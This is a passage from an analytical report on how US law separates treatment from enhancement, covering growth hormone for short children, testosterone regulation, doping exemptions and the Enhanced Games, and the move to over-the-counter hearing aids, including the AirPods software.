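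Much of what parents hope to gain from extra height is a positional advantage, such as a boy standing out on a basketball court because he is taller than the others. If every boy grew five centimetres more, their order would stay the same, and families would have paid for years of injections without gaining an advantage. Each family could still have good reason to buy the hormone, because a child who went without it would fall behind. MTLR calls the possible result an "arms race".

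Some benefits of height do not depend on being taller than other people. If one child grows tall enough to reach a cupboard or meet an employer's minimum height, no other child loses anything. A low height cut-off for treatment also limits competition over height, because the hormone goes to children who are catching up with their peers. A gain of 3.7 centimetres would move a child at the cut-off from about the 1st percentile to about the 4th.

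The race would really begin if children of ordinary height took the hormone too, and some parents have asked for it. In the Los Angeles Times' *When average fails to reach parents’ expectations*, the paediatric endocrinologist Anna Haddal describes a couple who wanted it for two healthy boys on course for average height. She refused, but could not be sure that every doctor would. Henry Anhalt, one of the FDA's advisers, had never seen a child above the 5th percentile for whom he would prescribe it, and colleagues gave similar limits. He admitted that doctors might answer differently with a crying family in the office. A cutoff at the 5th percentile would include about 180,000 children per birth year, four times as many as the FDA's.

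Insurers were stricter, and coverage became harder to get the further a child's height was above the FDA's threshold, according to HealthDay, which put the drug's cost at $10,000 to $25,000 a year in 2003. The Pink Sheet's *Humatrope for short stature* reports that Lilly also agreed not to advertise to consumers and to market the new use only to paediatric endocrinologists. Lilly expected only about 10% of eligible children to take the hormone, partly because many families would not want up to six injections a week for years.

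### The ban on supplying it for other uses

Adults became interested in growth hormone because the body makes less of it with age. In 1990 researchers led by Daniel Rudman gave it for six months to 12 men aged 61 to 81. The men gained lean tissue and lost fat, and an industry grew up to sell the hormone as an anti-ageing treatment. According to the title of a 1996 trial cited in *Bureaucrats vs. Physicians* (Cronin, 2008), the hormone improved older men's body composition "but not functional ability". It can also cause swelling, joint pain and carpal tunnel syndrome, and may raise the risk of diabetes.

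Congress restricted growth hormone in the same year as Rudman's study, while dealing with steroids in sport. It made anabolic steroids controlled substances but left growth hormone off the list. Louis Underwood, who spoke for paediatric endocrinologists, had warned that listing the hormone would disrupt research and that classmates might tease children for taking a controlled drug. Congress instead put a separate ban into section 333 of the federal food and drug law.

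The ban applies to anyone who knowingly distributes the hormone or possesses it with intent to distribute. It permits distribution only for "the treatment of a disease or other recognized medical condition", where the health secretary has authorised the use and a physician has ordered it. Offenders face up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the case involves someone under 18. People who only take the hormone themselves commit no offence under this section. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, reproduces the full text.

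This is a rare exception to doctors' freedom to prescribe approved drugs off-label, but lawyers disagree about how far it goes. The FDA reads the law as requiring the health secretary to have authorised every use, which would make any off-label prescription a crime. Cronin infers from a 1998 Justice Department manual that prosecutors took a looser view, under which doctors may prescribe growth hormone for any disease and only "other recognized medical conditions" need authorisation. Congress added the wording late in its deliberations and left no record of what it meant. Cronin argues that courts need not follow the FDA's reading, because the agency set it out only in letters, which carry little legal weight.

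On the strict reading, the ban also covered prescribing the hormone to healthy short children before 2003. Wolfe told the FDA's advisers that an estimated 10,000 of them were already receiving it, so their doctors would have been committing felonies punishable by up to ten years in prison. The FDA responded by approving the hormone for these children.

For adults, the dispute matters less in practice than who counts as deficient, because even Rick Collins, a lawyer who defended hormone treatment before an anti-ageing congress, accepted that ageing is neither a disease nor a recognised medical condition. The FDA approved the hormone for adults with a deficiency in 1996. Under the label, a patient must fail a stimulation test and have a cause such as pituitary disease or radiation treatment, or have been deficient since childhood. Critics say that some doctors instead measure IGF-1, a substance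 the body makes in response to growth hormone, and diagnose a deficiency if the level is below that of a young adult.

Comparing 60-year-olds with 25-year-olds makes many healthy people patients simply because they have aged, and the share who fall below the threshold rises with age. The threshold for children compares them with others of their own age, so the share who qualify stays at about 1.2%.

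### Genentech and the record of enforcement

The best-known growth hormone prosecution was for off-label promotion, not for breaking the 1990 ban. Genentech pleaded guilty in 1999 to promoting Protropin for unapproved uses between 1985 and 1994, mainly in children who were short for reasons other than a deficiency. It paid $50 million, of which $30 million was a criminal fine and $20 million reimbursed public insurance programmes. Nordenberg (1999), writing in the FDA's magazine, calls this the first criminal prosecution of a drug company for breaking the agency's rules on off-label promotion. The FDA put the company's gain from the unapproved uses at about $20 million, well below the penalty. But the guilty plea came eight years after the newspaper article that prompted the investigation, and four years after the plea the FDA approved Lilly's hormone for some of the same kinds of children.

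An FDA investigator told Nordenberg that it was "one thing" for a doctor to decide how to use a drug and "quite another matter" for its maker to promote an unapproved use. That distinction is the ordinary rule for off-label drugs, but it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's position that a doctor who prescribes growth hormone off-label breaks federal law.

Later cases against companies also concerned marketing. In 2005, Serono agreed to plead guilty over Serostim, a growth hormone for AIDS patients with wasting. The company had tried to redefine wasting, and a federal prosecutor said that about 85% of the prescriptions were unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serono to Admit Guilt in AIDS Drug Case*. In 2007, Pfizer agreed to pay $34.7 million over its growth hormone Genotropin, including $15 million for promoting unapproved uses.

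Prosecuting individual doctors is harder. The Justice Department's manual advised that prosecutors would need evidence that the doctor was in effect a drug dealer, and suggested undercover purchases. A willing customer has little reason to complain, and a diagnosis in the file gives the doctor a defence. In 2004, 14 years after the ban, the government estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 older Americans were taking the hormone to counter ageing.

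The evidence since then is thin. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Human Growth Hormone* (2019) calls prescribing the hormone to ageing adults illegal and lists anti-ageing clinics and internet pharmacies as the main suppliers. It describes such use as increasing but gives no number of users. Police sent forensic laboratories between one and 16 samples of the hormone a year from 2015 to 2018. TRAC lists six convictions in fiscal 2026 under all of section 333, which also covers many other offences involving food, drugs and devices. Prosecutors may have charged some sellers under other laws, but there is little sign of a sustained campaign against clinics.

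The diagnostic threshold appears to have controlled use better than the criminal ban, mainly because insurers had a reason to apply it. An insurer can check a child's height against a chart before paying, whereas a prosecutor has to disprove a diagnosis after the sale. The ban may still have helped by deterring cautious doctors and keeping drug companies from advertising the hormone for ageing, though nobody knows how many more adults would have taken it otherwise. But even with the ban, 25,000 to 30,000 older people were taking it, not far short of the roughly 40,000 children Lilly expected to treat with the FDA's approval.

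The threshold also worked partly because the hormone was expensive. If most families could afford it without insurance, little except doctors' willingness to refuse would keep it from children of average height.

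## Testosterone for deficiency, ageing and sport

Testosterone is the main male sex hormone. It maintains muscle, bone, sperm production and sexual desire. The testicles make most of it, on a signal from the pituitary gland. Chemists first made it in the 1930s, and the FDA approved it in the 1950s for hypogonadism, a shortage caused by a medical problem in the testicles or other organs (Perrone, 2026, *Only 12% of testosterone prescriptions are medically necessary*). The first patients it was approved for included men who had lost both testicles and men with Klinefelter syndrome, a genetic condition that keeps the testicles from making enough testosterone (Harvard Health, *What men should know about proposed changes for testosterone therapy*).

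For men with a deficiency, testosterone is plainly treatment, because it replaces something their bodies should make. Its use then spread to athletes and bodybuilders, who took far more than a healthy body produces, and to ageing men, who wanted the levels they had when they were young.

### Athletes and the 1990 steroid law

Soviet weightlifters were using testosterone by the early 1950s. John Ziegler, a doctor who worked with the US weightlifting team, learned of this in 1954 and later gave American lifters Dianabol, an anabolic steroid that the drug company Ciba introduced in 1958. Anabolic steroids, which include testosterone and its chemical relatives, build muscle. From the 1970s East Germany gave them to thousands of athletes, including teenage girls who did not know what the pills were. Olympic officials began testing for steroids in 1976.

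Many doctors doubted that steroids worked in healthy men until Shalender Bhasin and colleagues published a controlled trial in 1996. For ten weeks they gave 43 healthy men a weekly injection of either a placebo or 600 milligrams of testosterone, about six times the usual replacement dose. Some in each group also lifted weights. Those who took testosterone and lifted weights gained about six kilograms of lean tissue, and even those who took it without training grew stronger. The evidence that testosterone builds muscle in healthy people is much better than the evidence that stimulants help them think.

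The long-term harm is harder to measure, because no ethics board would let researchers give healthy men such doses for years. The best evidence comes from men who chose to take steroids. Anti-doping officers in Denmark test members of ordinary gyms, and a 2024 study followed 1,189 men penalised for steroid use. Over about 11 years, they died at nearly three times the rate of other men their age. Steroid users may take other risks too, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference.

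In 1990, two years after the Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson lost an Olympic title for taking a steroid, Congress passed the Anabolic Steroids Control Act, which put testosterone and related steroids in Schedule III from 1991. The American Medical Association objected that steroids did not cause the kind of dependence that justifies scheduling a drug. The Act made it a federal crime to possess testosterone without a prescription. But unlike amphetamine, testosterone had no production quota, so companies could make as much as doctors would prescribe.

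The law did not end non-medical use. The psychiatrist Harrison Pope and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 2.9 to 4 million Americans had taken anabolic steroids at some time. Most were recreational lifters who wanted to look more muscular, and no sports federation tested them.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in 2025 that doctors had prescribed too little testosterone since the doping scandals of the 1990s, and that its status as a Schedule III controlled substance discourages some patients. That may be true of individual patients and doctors, but testosterone already had that status when it became one of the fastest-growing prescription drugs in the United States in the early 2000s.

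### "Low T" and the 2015 limit

Testosterone declines gradually as men age. The symptoms of a shortage include tiredness, low mood, weight gain and weak sexual desire, which are also common in men with normal levels. Jamin Brahmbhatt, a Florida urologist who treats low testosterone, told Michigan Public's *Who really needs testosterone?* (2026) that he had suspected several times that he had it himself. His levels were normal, and he attributed his symptoms mainly to sleep and stress.

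Drug companies made use of this overlap. Testosterone gels, which men rub into the skin daily instead of having injections, reached the US market in 2000. In the early 2010s manufacturers spent millions on television advertisements about "low T". The makers of AndroGel, the leading gel, ran a website with a quiz that asked men whether they fell asleep after dinner or felt sad or grumpy. The rules on drug promotion generally don't cover advertisements that describe a condition without naming a drug, so companies could reach ageing men without claiming that their product was approved for them. Perrone reports that sales passed $2 billion in 2013, although the FDA had not approved the drugs for most of the symptoms in the advertisements.

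The FDA estimated that 1.3 million Americans received testosterone prescriptions in 2010 and 2.3 million in 2013. Jacques Baillargeon and colleagues examined insurance records for almost 10 million men aged 30 or over and found that the share using testosterone rose from 0.52% in 2002 to 3.20% in 2013, then fell to 1.67% in 2016.

In March 2015 the FDA told manufacturers to state on the label that testosterone's safety and effectiveness had not been established for "age-related hypogonadism". They also had to warn of a possible increase in heart attacks and strokes, and to run trials to test whether the increase was real. Testosterone use was already falling by then, so the label change cannot explain the whole decline. In late 2013 and early 2014, two widely reported studies had linked testosterone to heart attacks, and lawsuits followed.

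Those studies were weak. *Cardiovascular safety of testosterone therapy* (Zitzmann, Rastrelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one had mistakenly included women in its data. In that study's raw figures, men on testosterone had half as many adverse events as untreated men, and the apparent danger emerged only after statistical adjustment. The other study recorded which men had received prescriptions but not whether they took the drug. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee reviewed the same evidence as the FDA and found it inconsistent. A health scare based on doubtful evidence may therefore have reduced prescribing as much as the label did.

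The limit left doctors free to prescribe testosterone off-label, and prescribing recovered. The data company IQVIA counted 7.3 million US prescriptions in 2019 and more than 11 million in 2024. Online clinics wrote some of these prescriptions. In 2022 the urologist Justin Dubin and colleagues reported that most of seven such companies were willing to prescribe to a secret shopper whose testosterone was normal. Only one asked basic screening questions, such as whether he planned to have children, which matters because taking testosterone stops sperm production, sometimes permanently.

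Professional guidelines recommend testosterone only for men with symptoms and two blood tests that confirm a low level. Perrone cites a study by Michigan researchers in which 12% of men with a prescription met those criteria. A man whose doctor skipped the second test may still have a deficiency, so the headline on Perrone's article goes too far in calling this the share of prescriptions that are "medically necessary". But the figure shows that the diagnostic threshold limits testosterone prescribing much less effectively than it limits growth hormone prescribing for children.

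Many men would qualify for treatment even if doctors applied the threshold strictly. Doctors commonly set it at 300 nanograms of testosterone per decilitre of blood. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA panel calls for easing restrictions on testosterone replacement therapy for men* that Makary cited a study in which more than a third of men over 45 fell below that level. By comparison, 1.2% of children meet the growth hormone threshold.

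### The TRAVERSE trial

TRAVERSE was the main trial that the FDA had demanded in 2015. A group of manufacturers led by AbbVie paid for it, and Lincoff, Bhasin and colleagues reported the results in *Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone-Replacement Therapy* (2023). They randomly assigned 5,246 men at 316 American sites to a daily testosterone gel or a matching placebo. The men were 45 to 80 years old and had heart disease or a high risk of it. Each had at least one symptom of low testosterone and two morning blood tests showing a level below 300. An automated system adjusted the doses to keep levels between 350 and 750, and made sham adjustments for men on the placebo so that nobody could guess who was taking testosterone.

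Lincoff and colleagues counted deaths from heart and circulatory disease, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes over an average of 33 months. Of the men on testosterone, 182 (7.0%) had at least one of these events, compared with 190 (7.3%) on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, was 0.96, where 1 would mean no difference. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 1.17, so the data are compatible with anything from a 22% lower rate to a 17% higher one. That upper limit is well below the 50% increase the trial was designed to rule out.

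The men used the gel for only about 22 months on average, and 61% of those on testosterone stopped early. Stopping makes the two groups more alike, which could hide a risk from testosterone, so the researchers also ran the analysis without events that occurred more than a year after a man's last dose. The result hardly changed, with 154 events on testosterone and 152 on placebo. Missing data are a harder problem, because about a fifth of the men withdrew before the final visits began and nearly another fifth missed theirs.

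Other harms were more common on testosterone. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, affected 3.5% of men on testosterone and 2.4% on placebo. Sudden kidney injury affected 2.3% and 1.5%, and blood clots in the lungs 0.9% and 0.5%. Prostate cancer appeared in 12 men on testosterone and 11 on placebo, but it develops too slowly for such a short trial to show whether testosterone raises the risk. Fractures were 43% more common on testosterone, according to MDedge. This was unexpected because testosterone had made older men's bones denser in an earlier trial.

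Most participants in the TRAVERSE trial were older men whose testosterone was low without a severe disorder of the testicles or pituitary, a group for whom treatment is disputed. About 70% had diabetes, and their average body mass index was 35, well into the obese range. The trial excluded men with levels below 100 ng/dL, who have the clearest need for the drug. It also did not test testosterone as an enhancement, since it included no men with normal levels, no men under 45 and nobody taking the doses that bodybuilders use.

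The trial's doses were modest even for that group. After a year the typical man's level had risen by 148 from 227, which put it near the bottom of the target range. Steven Woloshin, a professor of medicine at Dartmouth, told Michigan Public that levels in everyday practice are typically higher. When presenting the results, Lincoff said they "should not be used to justify treatment in other populations" (Healio, 2023).

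Testosterone helps older men with confirmed low levels, but with fewer problems than "low T" advertisements implied. Perrone summarises government-funded trials in nearly 800 men, which found better erections, stronger sexual desire and slightly better mood, but little or no improvement in fatigue, memory or general well-being. Those last three were much of what the advertisements had offered to fix besides sexual symptoms.

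### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On February 28, 2025, the FDA told manufacturers to add the TRAVERSE results to their testosterone labels. Clarke's *FDA issues labeling changes for testosterone products following TRAVERSE, postmarket studies* (2025) reports that the agency recommended removing the language about heart attacks and strokes from the boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and required a new warning about raised blood pressure. The labels kept their limit on age-related use. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Recklessly Removes Boxed Warning for Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (2025) attacked the decision. TRAVERSE justified softening a warning that had rested on poor studies, but only for men like those in the trial, and the label covers every form of testosterone.

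On December 10, 2025, the FDA convened a panel of urologists and federal health officials to discuss testosterone. The panel called for approving it for more uses and suggested that it should no longer be a controlled substance. Eglovitch reports that Michael Davis, then deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, cautioned that extending the drug to broader populations would need more studies.

Critics objected to how the agency chose the panel. The FDA normally takes questions like this to an advisory committee, as it did with growth hormone for short children. It must then vet members more closely, publish briefing documents and give the public more notice, but these requirements didn't apply to the December panel. The panel was also drawn largely from doctors who prescribe testosterone, so it was likely to favour the drug. Stone (2026), in *What's behind the push to get more men on testosterone?*,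 reports that Woloshin complained of "breathless claims" at the meeting, including that testosterone lengthens life. Men with low testosterone die sooner on average, but they also tend to have other illnesses, so raising their levels may not extend their lives. Woloshin has testified in court against a testosterone manufacturer, and some of the drug's prominent supporters consult for manufacturers.

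In April 2026 the FDA invited companies to apply for a new indication for testosterone, low sexual desire in men with "idiopathic hypogonadism" (low testosterone with no known cause). Its Federal Register notice cited two published papers, one from TRAVERSE and one from the earlier trials in older men. Companies had little reason to seek the indication on their own, because doctors were already prescribing testosterone off-label.

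The proposed indication resembles idiopathic short stature, and the argument for treating it is similar. Martin Miner, who co-directs a men's health centre in Rhode Island and has consulted for testosterone companies, told Michigan Public that doctors treat high blood pressure whatever its cause and should do the same for low testosterone. The comparison is fair for a man whose symptoms and blood tests both indicate a deficiency. But obesity, poor sleep and stress can all lower testosterone, and Zitzmann and colleagues note that guidelines advise treating such causes first. Children with idiopathic short stature have no equivalent treatment to try before growth hormone injections.

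On June 18, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA was asking manufacturers to delete the limit on age-related use. It also asked them to rule out testosterone only for men whose prostate cancer has spread, instead of for all men with known or suspected prostate cancer, as HealthDay (2026) reports. Deleting the limit would not make ageing an approved use, so companies still could not promote the drug for it. But it would remove a sentence that cautious doctors could cite when refusing to prescribe it. Mulhall, a urologist on the December panel, had complained that many family doctors turned men away because the men did not fit the label.

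Other officials have spoken openly of testosterone as an enhancement. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has said he takes it as part of an "antiaging" protocol. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would screen service members for low testosterone and offer the hormone to help them perform at their "absolute best".

In August 2026 testosterone was still a controlled substance, and its label still limited it to men with an identifiable medical condition, according to Michigan Public. Neither appears to have changed by early December. Meanwhile, more menopausal women are using testosterone off-label. Specialists at an FDA workshop in September discussed this trend and cautioned that key questions about long-term safety remain open, according to ABC News' *FDA examines use of testosterone prescriptions for menopause* (2026).

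### Anti-doping and medical exemptions

Sport has made the strictest attempt to separate treatment from enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, publishes a list of banned substances and methods. It can ban anything that meets two of three conditions: it may improve performance, it may harm health, and it violates the "spirit of sport". Athletes are responsible for any banned substance that testers find in their bodies, even if they did not mean to take it. Top-level athletes must say where they will be for one hour each day so that testers can arrive unannounced. A first steroid offence can bring a four-year ban.

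Testosterone doping is hard to detect because every athlete's body makes testosterone. Laboratories compare it with epitestosterone, a related hormone that the body usually makes in similar amounts. Injecting testosterone raises the testosterone level but not the epitestosterone level, so a ratio above four to one leads to further analysis. Some people exceed that ratio naturally, while others have a gene variant that keeps their ratio low even after an injection. A second test measures carbon isotopes. Manufacturers make testosterone from plants such as soy, so it usually contains slightly less of the heavier carbon isotope than the body's own testosterone.

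Athletes can apply for a therapeutic use exemption if they have a diagnosed condition that needs the drug and there is no reasonable permitted alternative. The drug must be unlikely to improve performance beyond what the athlete would achieve in normal health, and the need for it must not result from earlier doping. These rules apply the normal-function account of medicine. For testosterone, WADA's guidance allows exemptions only for disorders of the testicles, pituitary or brain, not for low levels caused by ageing, obesity or overtraining. This is nearly the same distinction that the FDA adopted in 2015 and now proposes to remove.

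Medical exemptions give athletes a reason to seek a diagnosis, as does any rule that depends on one. In the early 2010s, several professional mixed martial arts fighters competed on testosterone with official permission. Past steroid use can cause low testosterone, so an exemption could reward a fighter for earlier doping. Nevada's athletic commission stopped granting these exemptions in 2014. After Major League Baseball banned amphetamines in 2006, exemptions for ADHD drugs rose from 28 that year to 103 the next. About 8% of players then had one, while surveys put ADHD at about 4% of American adults. Some of these players may have had previously undiagnosed ADHD, but the timing suggests that others may have sought a diagnosis to get around the ban.

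Abuse of medical exemptions is probably a small part of doping. WADA's medical staff found that fewer than 1% of athletes at the Olympic Games from 2010 to 2018 competed with an exemption, and that those athletes were not clearly more likely to win medals. Undetected doping is a much larger problem. Researchers surveyed athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships, using a method that hid which question each athlete was answering so that nobody could be identified, and estimated that 44% had doped in the previous year. Careless answers may have inflated that figure, but routine tests catch only 1% to 2% of athletes. Surprise tests, long bans and rules that don't require proof of intent have not kept healthy competitors off these drugs.

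### The Enhanced Games

On May 24, 2026, the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas allowed swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters to compete on drugs that WADA bans. Winners received $250,000, with a $1 million bonus offered for beating a world record. *Inside the Enhanced Games* (Farrant, 2026) reports that among the athletes who used drugs, 91% took testosterone, 79% growth hormone, 62% stimulants such as Adderall and 41% EPO, which raises the number of red blood cells.

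One athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He finished the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record. His time does not count as an official record, and he was also wearing a type of swimsuit that the sport has banned because it makes swimmers faster. Ben Proud of Britain, who had also taken drugs, missed the 50-metre butterfly record by 0.05 seconds. Most other results were well short of the records. The winning deadlift, for instance, was 475 kilograms, against a record of 510 (Mata, 2026, *Enhanced Games 2026*).

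Three winners said they had taken no drugs. One of them, the American sprinter Fred Kerley, won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final. Nobody can tell from the results how much the drugs helped, because we don't know how fast the same people would have been without them. The results also don't show that the drugs are ineffective, since the fields were small, athletes chose for themselves whether to take drugs, and those who did had only eight weeks of preparation.

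The organisers said that the FDA had approved all the medicines, but none of those approvals is for improving athletic performance. Distributing growth hormone for an unauthorised use is a federal crime.

The company behind the event sells many of the same substances to the public. *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas* (Dowling and Thurston, 2026) describes the event as a marketing campaign for the company's online medical service and its performance and longevity products. The invited audience consisted mainly of influencers, other online content creators and potential investors, many of whom told Dowling and Thurston that their trips had been paid for.

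## Hearing aids, sound amplifiers and earbuds

US law makes testosterone and growth hormone harder for healthy people to get than for patients, but for a long time it did the reverse with devices that amplify sound. A birdwatcher with normal hearing could order an amplifier from a catalogue, while a person with mild hearing loss had to go through a licensed professional to get much the same technology.

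### One technology, two purposes

A hearing aid picks up sound with a microphone, amplifies it and plays it into the ear. Companies have sold portable electric ones since about 1900. Modern aids boost quiet sounds more than loud ones, and they amplify some pitches more than others because people usually lose the high pitches first as they age.

Personal sound amplifiers, which companies were selling to hunters by the 1990s, can do much the same job as hearing aids. In 2017 Nicholas Reed and colleagues tested five of them on 42 older adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Without any device, the participants understood about 77% of speech in background noise. They understood 88% with a conventional hearing aid and 87% with the best amplifier. The worst amplifier lowered their score to 65%.

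The law distinguishes hearing aids from sound amplifiers by their intended use. FDA's *Regulatory Requirements for Hearing Aid Devices and Personal Sound Amplification Products* (2022) accepts that the technology may be similar. A product is a medical device if a company sells it to compensate for impaired hearing, but not if the company sells it to people with normal hearing for hunting, birdwatching or listening to a distant lecturer. An amplifier also becomes a medical device if the company suggests that it is a cheaper alternative to a hearing aid, or adjusts it to match a customer's hearing loss.

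The FDA also holds that amplifiers are not meant to affect the structure or function of the body. This is debatable, since the same words in the law would cover growing eyelashes, and hearing is a more obvious bodily function than that. The fact that an amplifier changes only the sound, not the ear, doesn't settle the matter, because the same is true of a hearing aid. The two products differ in the customer the seller has in mind.

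Sellers of amplifiers must report defects, but they don't have to show that their products help anyone, so there is little evidence about what amplifiers do for people with normal hearing. The clearest danger is that very loud sound can damage the ear.

### Professional fitting and its price

From 1977 the FDA required a doctor's examination before anyone bought a hearing aid, although adults could sign a waiver instead. States decided who could sell and fit the devices. An audiologist would find the quietest sound the customer could hear at each pitch and record the results on a chart called an audiogram. A formula then converted the audiogram into a target level of amplification. According to *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, the best practice is to check the result with a tiny microphone in the ear canal.

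Customers usually paid a single price for the device and these services. *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* cites an analysis that put the average price at about $2,500, which roughly 77% of Americans with hearing loss could not afford. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, does not cover hearing aids.

About 30 million Americans have hearing loss, and the FDA (2022) reported that only about a fifth of those who could benefit from a hearing aid sought help. *Evaluating the Safety and Usability of an Over-the-Counter Medical Device* gives an estimate of 15% for all adults with hearing loss, and *Facilitators and Barriers to Over-the-Counter Hearing Aid Use in People With Dementia* gives an estimate of 30% to 40% for older adults with hearing loss.

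Cost only partly explains why many people with hearing difficulty don't have hearing aids. Windmill's *Financial Influences Linked to Hearing Aid Purchases* reports that 29% of people with hearing difficulty and incomes below $50,000 had them, compared with 35% of those earning over $100,000. If price were the main obstacle, the gap should be much wider. The FDA also blamed stigma, because many people think a hearing aid makes them look old.

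### The 2022 rule

In 2017 Congress told the FDA to create a category of hearing aids that adults could buy without seeing a professional. The agency did not propose a rule until October 2021, after President Biden set a deadline, according to RAPS's *FDA creates new category of OTC hearing aids, issues PSAP guidance*. The final rule took effect on October 17, 2022.

Over-the-counter hearing aids are for adults with "perceived" mild to moderate hearing loss. The FDA decided not to require a hearing test or proof of age, so buyers diagnose themselves. Growth hormone and testosterone, by contrast, have diagnostic thresholds that a doctor or insurer can apply. A person with normal hearing who finds restaurants too noisy can buy a hearing aid without breaking any rule.

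The FDA instead restricted the product. An over-the-counter aid may produce no more than 111 decibels, or 117 if it automatically reduces amplification as the incoming sound gets louder. It must have a volume control and stay at least 10 millimetres from the eardrum. The agency had proposed limits of 115 and 120 decibels but lowered them after public comments.

Some researchers still consider the limits too high. *Extremely High Fitting Range and Dangerous Levels* cites a calculation by Chung and Zeng that a device within the rules could serve someone with an 80-decibel hearing loss, which is severe. Buyers with nearly normal hearing, who need the least amplification, are most at risk. A lower limit would protect them but make the aids less useful to people with moderate loss.

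### How AirPods became a hearing aid

On September 12, 2024, the FDA authorised software that turns Apple's AirPods Pro earbuds into an over-the-counter hearing aid. Users take a hearing test on an iPhone or enter an audiogram from a clinic. The phone calculates how much to amplify each pitch and sends the settings to the earbuds. Users can then adjust the volume, tone and balance. Only the software is legally a medical device. The FDA (2024) created a new class for such software and required clinical evidence for any version that users fit themselves.

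Apple's evidence came from 118 adults at three US sites, none of whom regularly used hearing aids, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)*. Everyone wore AirPods Pro for about a month. Apple's software set the amplification for 59 people, and an audiologist set it for the other 59 using a standard formula. Participants then rated the benefit on a questionnaire scored from 7 to 35. Apple had to show that the self-fitted group scored no more than 3 points below the audiologist-fitted group.

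The self-fitted group averaged 25.5 and the professionally fitted group 26.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.05 points in favour of self-fitting to 2.39 in favour of professional fitting. The study allowed a difference of up to 3 points, so Apple passed. The groups also did equally well on a test of understanding speech in noise, and nobody had a side effect from the device. But the result varied by site, and the FDA could not explain why. Self-fitted users scored about 1.5 points higher than professionally fitted users at the largest site and about 3 points lower at the other two. The agency did not consider this clinically significant, although the gap at those two sites was about the most that the study allowed overall.

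The study compared two ways of adjusting the same earbuds. Fortune (2024) reported that users found the earbuds "as beneficial as professionally fitted ones", which readers could take to mean ordinary hearing aids. The study also used audiograms from professionals for both groups, so it did not test the whole process a customer would follow at home. Apple checked its own hearing test separately, on 202 people, and found its results similar to a professional's.

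*Electroacoustic Verification Comparison of AirPods Pro 2nd and 3rd Generations* (Kim and Thibodeau, 2026) compared the earbuds with a conventional hearing aid. Kim and Thibodeau set each device for three typical patterns of hearing loss and measured its sound output in one person's ear canal. With settings for moderate loss at all pitches, both generations of AirPods produced 17 decibels less than the hearing aid at some pitches that matter for speech. A drop of 10 decibels sounds roughly half as loud. The gaps were generally smaller with settings for mild loss. Other users may get more or less amplification, since the study tested only one ear and one size of ear tip. The results suggest that AirPods suit people with mild loss better than those with moderate loss, though the FDA authorised them for both groups.

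Samsung followed Apple with software for its Galaxy earbuds, and the FDA cleared the software on July 31, 2026 (FDA, 2026). Because the new class already existed, Samsung only had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to Apple's. Its 103-person study was more realistic in one respect, because the self-fitted group used Samsung's own hearing test. That group reported about as much benefit as people fitted by an audiologist.

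### Prices and uptake since 2022

The best figures on American buyers come from MarkeTrak, a survey that the hearing aid industry's trade association commissions. The latest results are in *Are Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids Affordable, Accessible, and Satisfactory?* and in Dobyan and Powers (2025). Windmill gives the prices and ages.

| | Prescription aids | Over-the-counter aids |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults with hearing difficulty who own one | 39% | 6% |
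| Median price per aid | $1,560 | $150 |
| Median age of owners | 73 | 58 |
| Average daily use | 9.4 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Owners satisfied | 83% | 76% |
| Owners whose hearing a professional assessed | 97% | 72% |

Over-the-counter hearing aids are far cheaper than prescription aids and most owners like them, but few people have bought one. About a third of owners also have a prescription aid. The figures for over-the-counter owners are rough because the survey included only 136 people who owned just that kind. Some of them may also have mistaken an amplifier for a hearing aid, a confusion the FDA has noticed in the market.

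The FDA's rule lets people buy over-the-counter hearing aids without a professional, but only one in five owners reported getting no professional help. The agency had expected modest gains from the rule, estimating the average benefit at $63 million a year, or about $2 for each American with hearing loss.

Earbuds have spread faster. In a survey conducted mainly in October and November 2024, about 21% of adults with hearing difficulty owned a pair with a feature for improving hearing, such as one that amplifies the voice of the person in front of them. Apple was just releasing its hearing aid software at the time, so we can learn little from the survey about the effect of the FDA's decision. AirPods Pro 2 cost $249 a pair, less than most single prescription aids, and many people with hearing loss already owned them.

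Sales of conventional hearing aids are still rising. EHIMA's *Hearing aid sales* (2026) reports that the largest manufacturers sold 23.16 million worldwide in 2025. Annual growth slowed from 7.7% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025, according to Hearing Review. Competition from earbuds may have contributed, but worldwide totals cannot show whether it did.

### Consumer devices that move into medicine

AirPods partly reversed the usual course from treatment to enhancement. Apple launched AirPods Pro in 2019 for music and calls, and they gained a medical use five years later. Fierce Biotech's *FDA greenlights over-the-counter hearing aid features for Apple's AirPods* mentions a study that found some models met most of the criteria for hearing aids before Apple marketed them for that purpose. The reversal was only partial because the audiogram and the idea of amplifying each pitch to suit the listener came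 from medicine.

The Apple Watch has taken a similar path. The FDA authorised its heart-rhythm recording in 2018, and later its warnings of possible sleep apnoea and high blood pressure. The watch gained these medical functions one at a time, when millions of healthy people already owned it. Meanwhile, hearing aid makers are moving towards the consumer market. *Billion-dollar tech company Starkey unveils its newest hearing aid* (Lake, 2026) reports that Starkey wants its aids to be more of a "lifestyle device".

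Whether a product moves from enhancement to therapy or from therapy to enhancement affects how much anyone learns about it. Apple had to run a trial before it could offer its earbuds to people with hearing loss, whereas a drug can spread off-label to healthy people without a trial in that group.

### Hearing better than normal

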